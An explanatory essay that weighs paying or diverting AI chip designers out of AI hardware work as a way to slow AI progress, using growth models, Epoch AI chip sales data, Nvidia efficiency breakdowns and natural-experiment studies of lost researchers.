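# Moving chip designers out of AI hardware work as a way to slow it

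## The proposal and the people who design AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. OpenAI needed thousands of such chips to train GPT-4, at tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI hardware*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Each new generation does more computation for the same money and electricity, and a fairly small, highly paid group of engineers designs the chips. Some people who worry about the pace of AI have therefore asked whether moving those engineers to other work could slow it.

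A chip designer is an engineer who works on a chip's architecture, logic, verification or physical layout, rather than its manufacture. Two kinds of policy affect designers, retention and diversion. Retention means keeping skilled people with their present employer or country through pay, contracts or law. Diversion means moving them out of AI hardware into other work, or paying them to stay out of AI hardware. A payout is money given to a person on condition that they leave AI hardware work or stay out of it. Nobody appears to have tried diversion on AI chip designers at any scale, so the evidence about it is indirect.

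### Slowing everyone, or slowing one rival

A government might want AI hardware to improve more slowly everywhere because it fears what more powerful AI will do, whoever builds it. Or it might want one competitor to fall behind. People often argue for one of these aims with evidence that is relevant only to the other.

Keeping chip designers in their current jobs can slow a rival but does little to slow AI chip development worldwide. If a pay rise or a contract keeps an experienced Nvidia engineer from accepting an offer from Huawei, Huawei's programme suffers, but the same number of people are still improving AI chips. A payout that moves her into medical devices instead helps slow the whole field, because it loses her work until somebody replaces her. But a country that offers such payouts alone hurts its own position. If only American designers can claim them, Huawei gains ground.

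American policy has mostly sought to lead in AI hardware rather than slow it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made domestic chipmaking central while keeping export controls against adversaries, according to Digital Watch's *US pushes chip manufacturing to boost AI dominance*. Even those who disagree about loosening the controls take that aim for granted. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, argues that strict controls may fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

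The same policy can sometimes serve both aims. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese firms would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That argument is about models, and it would apply to chips only to the extent that Chinese designers learn from American products.

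### From architecture to the fab

Chip design begins with architecture. Architects decide how many arithmetic units a chip will have, how much memory will sit beside them, and how data will move within the chip and between chips. Architects of AI chips need to understand both circuits and the models that customers will want to run years later.

Logic designers then use a hardware language such as Verilog to describe what each block of the chip does on every tick of its clock. Engineers call this description register-transfer level code, or RTL. Synthesis software converts it into a network of logic gates. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, describe writing RTL as traditionally manual, error-prone and very slow, and the expertise it needs as scarce.

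Verification engineers check that a chip's logic matches its specification before anyone pays to manufacture it. They write tests, simulate the chip and sometimes prove properties of it mathematically. Verification seems to take most of the labour. Chen and colleagues cite industry reports that it accounts for perhaps 80% of design effort and that the share of chips that work first time is at its lowest since 2004. Accelerators add to the burden because engineers must check many variants quickly, with smaller teams than general-purpose processors get.

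Physical designers place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them. They must meet limits on timing, power and density and follow thousands of manufacturing rules. Large designs go through repeated rounds of routing, simulation and checking, which add weeks of delay. At all these stages, engineers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software to design and check the chip, and on a design kit specific to the factory that will make it.

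At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the factory, or fab. When the first chips come back, engineers run them in real systems and look for electrical faults that simulation missed. This is harder than the earlier checking because they can no longer observe or control most of the chip's internal signals. A serious mistake means another round of manufacturing. In 2012, one consultant estimated the cost of such a repeat at $20 million to $50 million for the 14-nanometre generation, and the cost of the full design of a complex chip at $200 million to $500 million.

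Chip firms rarely publish how long each stage of design takes, but one old case gives a rough idea of the total. Intel's Pentium 4, a 42-million-transistor processor released in 2000, occupied hundreds of engineers for all five years of the project, according to a 2005 study by Brown and Linden that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Slowing Moore's Law*. That implies at least a thousand engineer-years for one design. Modern chips have tens of billions of transistors, but design teams have not grown in proportion because software took over much of the work. The automation was uneven, though. Brown and Linden found that the hours of validation per million transistors had risen by 90%, compared with 52% for physical design and 17% for logic design.

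A programme to divert chip designers would remove the most labour by recruiting verification engineers. If the aim were instead to remove the judgement that is hardest to replace, the programme would probably recruit senior architects, of whom there are far fewer.

### How many designers there are, and where they work

Chen and colleagues count 78,100 hardware designers against 1,795,300 software developers, or about one for every 23, and call the gap a labour crisis. Both numbers appear to be US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts for 2022. The bureau's category of computer hardware engineers includes people who design circuit boards and routers as well as processors, and it excludes designers in Taiwan, India, Israel and China. The number of Americans who work on AI chips is very probably well below 78,100, but this figure is not enough to work out how far below.

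A few companies employ a large share of AI chip designers. Nvidia and AMD, both based in Santa Clara, California, sell GPUs to many customers. Broadcom helps other firms turn their plans into finished chips, including Google's TPUs. Amazon designs its Trainium chips through Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up it bought in 2015. Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, designs the Ascend line in China. Most of these companies own no leading-edge fab and pay the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips.

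Chip designers are concentrated in a few companies partly because their tools are expensive. Vendors typically license EDA software per engineer, and on the 2005 figures in *Slowing Moore's Law*, a company needed about $1 billion in revenue to design chips in-house at an efficient scale. In 2004, only the nine largest firms without their own factories had that much. Concentration would make designers easy to find, but it also means that anyone offering them payouts would be bidding against some of the richest companies in the world.

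Estimates of the size of the wider AI workforce depend on who is counted. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives a range from thousands of people, counting only the technical staff of leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. Chip designers are a better-defined group, but some cases are still unclear, since a verification engineer who works on phone chips today could be working on accelerators next year.

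### Where the idea came from

Gwern's essay, written in about 2012, is an early and detailed treatment of slowing hardware progress on purpose. Gwern was concerned with whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, which would need enormous computing power. He considered two ways to halt Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. One was to stop all research, after which manufacturers would find some further savings in existing methods and prices would then level off. The other was to let research continue without fabs, the factories that make chips, which would make the knowledge useless.

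Gwern chose the fabs as the target because they are few, expensive and impossible to hide, so the evidence in *Slowing Moore's Law* is about factories. In December 2010, a dip in power lasting about 0.07 seconds at one Toshiba plant cut the world's output of flash memory by 7.5% for the quarter. After floods in Thailand closed hard-drive factories in 2011, it took two years for the storage company Backblaze's price per gigabyte to return to its old level. Neither episode has much bearing on designers, because they can take their skills to another building.

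The discussion later extended to people. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists payments, negotiation and public criticism among the ways to get researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers to stop advancing AI. It also lists moving resources from dangerous research to other research, which is close to diverting chip designers. It presents these as possibilities and gives no prices or terms for the payments.

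Forum writers have discussed cruder versions. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* considers what would happen if GPU production fell by 95% for a few years, or if GPUs stopped getting faster, and suggests, as a guess, that persuading industry leaders might gain a few months or a year. One commenter replied that this amounted to asking Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that refused to take part would profit hugely. Others have favoured discouraging hardware research itself, because there would be no need to inspect factories that nobody had learned to build.

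The boldest payment scheme was for AI researchers rather than chip designers. It would have given a thousand leading researchers $1 million each, or $1 billion in total, to spend three months on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It also offered a further $100 million for a solution that specialists could not refute. Its proponents mostly expected the researchers to fail and conclude that the problem was hard. Critics replied that recipients might simply retire, that employers might threaten anyone who accepted, and that large payments to people in a field could attract more people to it. All three objections also apply to paying chip designers.

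*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes diversion more clearly in a footnote. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if the people who improve AI algorithms still number only in the hundreds or thousands, someone could pay them to do non-AI work or AI research of negligible risk. They cite as a precedent the American effort in the 1990s to move former Soviet weapons scientists into civilian projects. For chips, however, the supplement relies on shutting down production and monitoring suppliers. Applying the payment idea to chip designers is an extrapolation from their proposal.

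A small, voluntary form of diversion is already under way. 80,000 Hours encourages people with AI hardware expertise to move into policy and governance. In mid-2023, it estimated that 10 to 20 people concerned about existential risk were working full time on compute governance projects, and another 3 to 12 on forecasting AI progress from hardware trends. It also recommends jobs at companies like Nvidia to gain hardware expertise, but warns that the pay can make them hard to leave.

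Recent proposals rely more on law than on money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would limit AI training and ban dangerous research. Scher notes that the ban might extend to AI chip design. In that case, inspectors could work with the three main vendors of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, to control who uses their tools, and could examine newly made chips for forbidden improvements. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative.

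In testimony published on openparliament.ca, machine-learning researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most robust way to stop AI development is to stop building the chips, and to stop building and maintaining the factories that make them. Supporters of dismantling the supply chain have also proposed government buyouts of the companies, and surveillance of former industry staff so that nobody restarts the work in secret. A buyout would compensate the companies' owners, but not necessarily their engineers.

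AI workers have also considered withdrawing their own labour. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) asks whether researchers might pledge to pause work if certain conditions were met, at their own risk and without payouts. Two months later, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted Washington to support international work on tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask any company to do so. The plans that AI Futures Project published in response would regulate how companies use computing power, for instance by reserving 70% of it for outside customers, and would not move chip designers to other work.

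### The case for slowing AI hardware, and the case against

The case for the proposal starts with the claim that safety research needs time at each stage of AI development. Joe Carlsmith makes this claim in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* and argues that human extinction could result if developers lack that time. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He wants societies to be able to slow or stop AI development, but does not conclude that everyone should stop now.

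Hardware looks like a good place to slow AI. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* quotes researchers who describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", with an extremely concentrated supply chain. Better designs also matter a great deal. The analyst Saif Khan, cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor is equivalent to 26 years of Moore's-law improvement. If designs stopped improving, AI companies could still grow, but only by buying more chips and more electricity.

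Deliberate restraint also has precedents. Grace points out that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year, and that countries have almost entirely avoided human cloning without a treaty. Competition between states need not rule out restraint either. Carlsmith imagines two countries in which the chance of extinction is 50% if his own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so even a selfish government can do better by holding back too. If the rival rushes, however, rushing is the better response. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument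 fails for a government that thinks the danger is imaginary.

The first objection to the proposal is economic. Cheaper computing benefits nearly every industry, and *Slowing Moore's Law* concedes that holding back progress would act like a price floor on processing power, hurting poor countries among others. Gwern says bluntly that delaying economic growth kills people. A slowdown aimed only at AI chips would do less damage, but it would also delay any good AI might do in medicine and science.

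The proposal might not make AI much safer either. Existing chips would keep running, and better algorithms would get more out of them. Scher says that controlling computing power alone would let progress continue through algorithms and data, and a commenter on *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from AI Futures Project, fears that researchers will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another common objection concerns "hardware overhang", a stock of idle computing power that a later AI system could suddenly put to use. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the idea that a steady stream of smarter AIs would teach people to make them safe. The overhang objection is also weaker against this proposal than against a pause in AI training, because slower chip design would shrink the stock of computing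 power.

The political objections are harder to answer. Carlsmith himself worries that international restraint would concentrate power, and that cautious countries would lose ground to authoritarian ones. Many governments also want the opposite of a slowdown. The American *2025 AI Action Plan* (ETO AGORA, 2025) directs agencies to widen researchers' access to computing power. Chen and colleagues urge the US National Science Foundation to train more people for chip design and to automate more of the work. They see the shortage of designers as a problem to solve. A diversion programme would be trying to worsen that shortage while public money was being spent to end it.

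Whether moving designers could still slow AI hardware depends on four questions. The first is whether losing designers slows development, or whether the remaining engineers and their software make up the difference. The second is whether designers' skills transfer to other work, which would give them somewhere useful to go, and to rival firms, which would mean some harm in letting them join a competitor. The third is whether anyone can enforce a restriction across borders, since an engineer can take a job in another country. The fourth is whether payouts draw new people into chip design who train for the field in order to be paid to leave it.

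## What growth models predict when chip designers leave

Economists who study growth use an equation that relates the size of a research workforce to the pace of improvement it achieves. They call it the idea production function, and it gives a rough estimate of how much a loss of chip designers would slow AI hardware. One version is:

growth of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the computation that a dollar buys. Its growth is the percentage improvement per year.
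- S is research effort, usually a number of researchers adjusted for their quality.
- α (alpha) is a constant that converts research effort into improvement.
- λ (lambda) determines how much faster the technology improves when more people work on it at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
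- β (beta) determines how quickly further improvement gets harder as the technology advances. If β is 0, a workforce of constant size can achieve the same percentage improvement every year. If β is above 0, the workforce has to keep growing to sustain that pace.

Suppose 20% of AI chip designers leave, and they are no better or worse than those who stay. S falls to 0.8 of its old value, while α and A are initially unchanged. If λ is 1, improvement slows by 20%. If λ is 0.75, it slows by about 15%. If λ is 0.5, the new rate is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, times the old one, so improvement slows by about 11%. Nobody appears to have measured λ for chip design.

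### The research behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of equation to Moore's law. A is the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. To calculate S, the paper adds up each year's research and development (R&D) spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip manufacturing equipment, then divides the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is roughly the number of graduates that the money could have hired, so an engineer who earns twice the average counts as two researchers.

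On this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at the same rate. Research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The 2017 paper had not been peer reviewed, but Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

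The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Productivity fell 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's R&D was about semiconductors. A broader measure gave a 26-fold fall, and counting only Intel's research gave a 347-fold fall, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 0.2 for Moore's law, dividing the 7% annual fall in research productivity by the 35% annual growth in transistors. Their estimate for the American economy as a whole is 3.4. So ideas for better chips have become harder to find quite slowly relative to how much chips have improved. Research productivity fell quickly because chips were improving quickly, with ever more people working on them.

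A low β means the effects of losing designers would last. A smaller workforce makes less progress, so the problems it reaches are somewhat easier than they would otherwise have been, and its pace partly recovers. With the Moore's-law values and λ at 1, a 20% slowdown shrinks to about 17% after three years and 11% after ten. If the workforce stays 20% smaller than it would have been but grows at its old rate, the technology eventually falls a little over three years behind, which is how long the workforce takes to grow back to its original size.

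These numbers may not apply well to AI chip designers. Transistor counts depend heavily on manufacturing, and much of the R&D in the sample paid for better factories and machines. Bloom and colleagues also assumed that λ is 1 rather than estimating it. They argue that pay already adjusts for differences in talent, and they report that setting λ at 0.75 only reduces the annual fall in productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. But they say there is no consensus on the right value, and that the short-run value may differ from the long-run one. Their data also describe a workforce that grew enormously, so sudden losses of researchers in other fields are better evidence of what happens when a workforce shrinks.

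Some economists also doubt that constant percentage growth is the right measure of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, points out that doubling the density of a chip that is already 32 million times as dense as a 1970 chip is a much bigger achievement than the first doubling. Measured by transistors added rather than doublings, researchers' productivity has soared. This is a serious objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it matters less here. The 20% example compares two workforces facing the same technology on the same day, so the choice of measure doesn't affect it.

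### Who leaves, and how long the effect takes

The effect of a programme would depend on which designers took the money. Suppose that the 20% who leave earned 40% of the industry's design payroll, and that pay is a fair measure of what each person contributes. Effective research effort then falls by 40%, and improvement slows by 40% if λ is 1 or by 23% if λ is 0.5. If the leavers earned only 10% of the payroll, the corresponding slowdowns are 10% and 5%. Paying everyone the same amount would probably lead to a result closer to the second case, because the payout is worth more to a junior engineer than to a senior architect with a large grant of Nvidia shares.

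The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable, apart from their quality, but chip designers specialise. In a three-year project with 1,000 engineers, 50 might design the circuits that connect the processor to its memory. Those circuits take a year, and nobody can finish the chip without them. If 25 of the 50 leave and nobody else can do their work, the circuits take two years and the chip is a year late, although the project has lost only 2.5% of its staff. If the circuits would have been ready six months before anyone needed them, the chip is only six months late. The largest effect per payout would therefore come from specialities with few people and no slack in their schedules.

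Competition, by contrast, makes departures matter less. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design chips for much the same calculations, and some of their engineers are solving the same problems. If the company with the second-best chip loses a team, customers can still buy the best one, and the frontier hardly changes. This duplication is one reason to think λ is below 1.

Any loss, whatever its size, would take years to show up in the chips that customers buy. Chips now in verification or manufacturing already contain the leavers' work, and new designs can take years, as the Pentium 4 did. A finished chip can also stay on the market for years. In sales data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Nvidia's H100 and H200 appear in every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Nvidia was shipping the next generation, Rubin, in autumn 2026, but Epoch AI noted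 that the company had recorded no Rubin sales for the quarter ending in July. A programme that removed designers in 2027 might have little effect on the chips available in 2028, and its main effect might be to delay a generation due around 2030.

Hardware also improves in jumps. Epoch found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If companies normally release a generation every two years and design work runs at 80% of its old speed, the gap between generations grows to two and a half years. It would therefore be hard to tell from a year or two of sales data whether a programme to move designers out was working.

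### Better chips and more chips

AI companies get more computing power by buying better chips and by buying more of them. Designers mainly affect chip quality. The computing power customers buy in a year equals their spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so slower chip improvement has a limited effect if spending is growing fast.

To see how limited, suppose performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and spending grows 3-fold. Computing power then grows 4.2-fold a year. Since the two growth rates multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit between them, and better chips account for ln 1.4 ÷ ln 4.2, or 23%, of the growth. The delay from slowing chip improvement is:

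delay = length of the slowdown × size of the slowdown × share of growth due to better chips

A 20% slowdown for three years sets chip improvement back by 7.2 months. Multiplying that by 23% gives a delay of 1.7 months in total computing power. At the end of the three years, customers are buying about 18% less computing power than they would have without the slowdown, but at a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year they make up the difference in under two months.

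Recent figures give a longer delay. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation. Its overview *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year, although the two estimates cover somewhat different periods. Better chips then account for 44% of the growth in computing power, and the same slowdown delays computing power by 3.1 months. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar, 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold, gives a delay of 2.4 to 4 months.

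The answer also varies widely from year to year. Quarterly spending in Epoch's data totals about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, in constant dollars.

| Period or assumption | Annual growth in performance per dollar | Annual growth in spending | Share of growth due to better chips | Delay from a 20% slowdown lasting three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1.4× | 3× | 23% | 1.7 months |
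| 2023 to 2024 | 1.23× | 3.1× | 15% | 1.1 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.91× | 1.6× | 57% | 4.1 months |
| Recent trend | 1.49× | 1.7× | 44% | 3.1 months |

In the boom that followed ChatGPT, companies got most of their extra computing power by spending more. By 2025 spending was growing more slowly and Blackwell had arrived, so chip quality mattered more. If spending stopped growing, the delay would be the full 7.2 months. A diversion programme would therefore cause a longer delay when AI companies were running short of money than in a boom.

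An older estimate attributes somewhat more of the growth to better chips. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation, reproduces Epoch's finding that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. This even split implies a delay of 3.6 months. But newer chips cost more, so performance per chip overstates how much designers improved performance per dollar. According to Epoch, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 at about 5.5 times the price, making it about 37 times as cost-effective.

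Some buyers run out of electricity before they run out of money. They can't make up for slower chip improvement simply by buying more chips, so the relevant measure for them is performance per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the record power capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that about 70% of the growth at the largest sites comes from more power and the other 30% from more computation per watt. The delay at those sites comes to 2.2 months.

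None of these delays is long, and larger programmes would lengthen them less than one might expect. The recent trend implies that stopping chip improvement completely for three years would cause a delay of about 16 months. Stopping it completely would take far more than a payout scheme for a fifth of the workforce.

### How much of the improvement comes from design

The calculation so far assumes that losing 20% of designers slows all chip improvement by 20%. But some of that improvement comes from factories making smaller transistors, memory companies making faster memory, and packaging engineers joining several pieces of silicon into one product.

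Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published the best-known breakdown of the company's gains. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a presentation to a National Academies workshop, Dally (2024) says that the speed at which one Nvidia chip can run a trained AI model rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years. The table lists his factors, with each factor's share of the total on a logarithmic scale and a rough judgement about who does the work.

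| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total | Who mainly does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 32× | 41% | Chip designers and AI researchers |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 30% | Chip designers |
| Better manufacturing process | 3× | 13% | Fab and equipment engineers |
| Sparsity | 2× | 8% | Chip designers and AI researchers |
| Larger die size | 2× | 8% | Packaging engineers and chip designers |

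Shorter number formats account for the largest gain. In 2012, Nvidia's chips did AI calculations with 32-bit numbers, and its newest chips in 2024 could use 4-bit numbers. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry and energy. AI researchers had to find ways to keep models accurate with such imprecise numbers, so chip designers deserve only part of the credit.

Complex instructions save energy by giving the chip more work per instruction. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a simple multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies small blocks of numbers together takes 110 picojoules, and Dally puts the overhead at 22%. Sparsity means skipping calculations with numbers that are zero. The gain from die size comes from Nvidia's B200, which joins two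 dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, to work as a single processor.

Number formats, instructions and sparsity together account for 79% of the gain. If losing designers slowed only that part, the 3.1-month delay would fall to 2.5 months. With λ at 0.5 instead of 1, it would be 1.3 months.

Dally's estimate of how much the manufacturing process contributes has been fairly stable. In the slides from his Hot Chips keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he divided a 1,000-fold gain over ten years into 16-fold from number formats, 12.5-fold from instructions, 2.5-fold from the manufacturing process and the rest from sparsity. The Next Platform, a computing news site, also attributed 2.5-fold of the same gain to process and clock speed, but 4-fold to number formats and about 100-fold to architecture. The line between formats and architecture is therefore somewhat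 arbitrary, but manufacturing's share is small in both accounts. In a June 2026 lecture in Singapore, Dally again credited most of the 5,000-fold gain to formats, instructions, sparsity and packaging rather than process, according to a summary of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

This probably understates manufacturing's contribution. Smaller transistors made room for the circuits that the designers' new instructions needed. If fabs had stopped improving in 2012, many of the design gains would have been impossible or much smaller. A breakdown that multiplies separate factors can't capture this dependence. Dally also works for a company that designs chips and pays others to make them. His figures describe peak speed rather than what customers achieve in practice.

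His largest item is also largely missing from the Epoch figures in the delay calculation. Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the width of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide counts as no better. Moving from 32 bits to 4 bits makes numbers eight times narrower, so Epoch's figures omit a factor of 8 from Dally's 32-fold gain. For customers who can use the shorter numbers, chips have improved faster than Epoch's 49% a year, and they would lose more if that improvement slowed.

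That source of improvement may be running out, because a 4-bit number can't be shortened much. In 2024, Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times as efficient again, and better models to add another factor of 10 to 100. If the easiest gains are gone, β for AI chips may be higher than the 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for Moore's law.

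Dally's breakdown omits memory because he counted only arithmetic. This is a large omission, since a chip that generates text often spends much of its time waiting for data, and faster memory can then help more than faster arithmetic. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory, has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Using an index that includes memory and communication between chips, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If spending grew about 1.7-fold, better hardware accounts for roughly 65% of the growth in capacity for running agents, and a 20% slowdown in all hardware improvement would cause a delay of nearly five months. However, memory manufacturers were presumably responsible for much of the gap between the two growth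 rates, and a programme for chip designers wouldn't reach most of their engineers.

### How buyers would respond

These delay estimates all depend on the strong assumption that customers would spend the same amount on AI chips even if the chips were worse. On the recent trend, a 20% slowdown lasting three years leaves performance per dollar 21% below where it would have been. An AI company determined to train a particular model on schedule could spend 27% more to compensate. If the whole industry did the same, the extra spending would be about $53 billion a year at 2025 levels. Another company might decide that computing had become too expensive and spend less.

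Economists would describe these responses with an elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in the amount of computing power people buy when its price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, total spending stays the same and the delay is 3.1 months. If it is 0.5, buyers mostly pay the higher price and the delay is about 1.6 months. If it is 2, they cut back sharply and the delay is about 6.3 months. The delay can't be pinned down here because neither the growth equation nor Epoch's sales figures give the elasticity, which could differ between a company racing to train the best model and a bank deciding whether to use a chatbot.

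Chip companies could also absorb some of the loss by cutting prices. Nvidia would have to charge 21% less to give customers the performance per dollar they would otherwise have had, and Epoch describes Nvidia's margins as relatively high. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch's data, partly because Epoch counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Competition from Google and Amazon would probably push Nvidia's prices down if only Nvidia had lost designers, but there would be less pressure on any company if they all had.

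Slower improvement also keeps old chips useful for longer. Accelerators bought today may be uncompetitive in a few years, but that risk shrinks if the next generation is late or disappointing. Some companies would therefore keep running chips they would otherwise have scrapped, and others would buy now instead of waiting. Both responses increase the computing power in use, which the delay calculation misses because it counts only new sales.

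Chip companies would also try to replace the people they lost. Bloom and colleagues suggest that semiconductor research grew so quickly because demand for better chips made it worth paying for, even as each researcher achieved less. The same demand would give companies reason to raise salaries, recruit from other parts of the chip industry and rely more on AI design tools. If they made up the loss within a year, a slowdown planned for three years would last one, and the 3.1-month delay would shrink to about one month.

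## What happened when research fields lost skilled people or laws limited their movement

A growth equation can show how much a smaller workforce would slow chip improvement, but not whether the remaining engineers and new recruits would make up the loss. Economists have studied that question in other fields, using events such as dismissals, deaths, emigration and changes in the law that suddenly removed researchers or changed where they could work. None of the studies isolates chip designers, so applying the results to them requires some care.

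### How a natural experiment works

If researchers leave a field because it is running out of ideas, its output would have fallen even if they had stayed, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of their departure. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an event that the researchers did not choose and that was unrelated to how well their work was going.

Most of these studies compare two changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two groups of laboratories each publish 100 papers a year. The first group loses some senior scientists to sudden illness and drops to 90 papers. The second group loses nobody and rises to 105. The estimated effect is:

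(90 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −15 papers a year

The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the deaths. Nobody can prove that, but economists can check whether they did so before the deaths. The method also assumes that the deaths didn't affect the second group. If laboratories in that group had hired people away from the first, their gain would make the loss look bigger than it was. Chip companies hire from each other constantly, so a study of one company's losses would have to account for this.

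### Scientists and buildings in Nazi Germany

In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities. Some science departments lost many people and others lost none. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed some university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these uneven losses to compare how much people and facilities contribute to research.

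When a department lost 10% of its human capital (its people), its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital (its buildings) reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second would move it to about the 48th. The loss of leading scientists did the most damage.

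The German result is the best evidence that losing many researchers can do lasting harm, but German universities had unusual trouble replacing people. They were recruiting under a dictatorship, then during a war, and then in an occupied country. Nvidia, by contrast, can offer high salaries to engineers from almost anywhere. The German result is therefore closer to a case where designers leave and can't be replaced.

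It also doesn't show that equipment matters little in general. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and persistent fall in output. Lecture halls and offices are fairly easy to rebuild, but a scientist may have spent years building an instrument. If a programme diverted chip designers, the remaining engineers would still have their employers' software, test equipment and old designs to work with.

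### What a lost colleague takes from those who stay

A designer who leaves may also make former colleagues less productive. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, measured this effect among American inventors by linking patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012. They matched each of 4,714 inventors who had died at or before the age of 60 with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

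The two groups followed similar trends until the deaths, then diverged. Eight years later, the bereaved inventors' total earnings were 4% lower than they would otherwise have been, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The fall in patents averaged about 9% over all the years observed after a death.

The gap may have opened slowly because inventions take time. In the first year or so after a death, the survivors were still filing patents on earlier work, and the effect was most gradual in technologies where patenting is slow. Chip design is also slow, so the effect of losing designers would probably build up gradually.

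Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only when particular people work together. Two engineers might know which of the other's estimates to trust, for instance, or how to divide a problem without a long meeting. Several results support this explanation:

- The effect was larger when the two inventors had worked together more intensively.
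- Most of the lost patents were ones that the survivor would have invented jointly with the person who died. The survivor's other patents fell by much less.
- General disruption at the company did not explain the result. The researchers checked this by studying the dead inventors' other coworkers, who had never shared a patent with them.
- The value of a partnership seemed to grow with experience. If some pairs had simply been a good match from the start, the pattern would have looked different.

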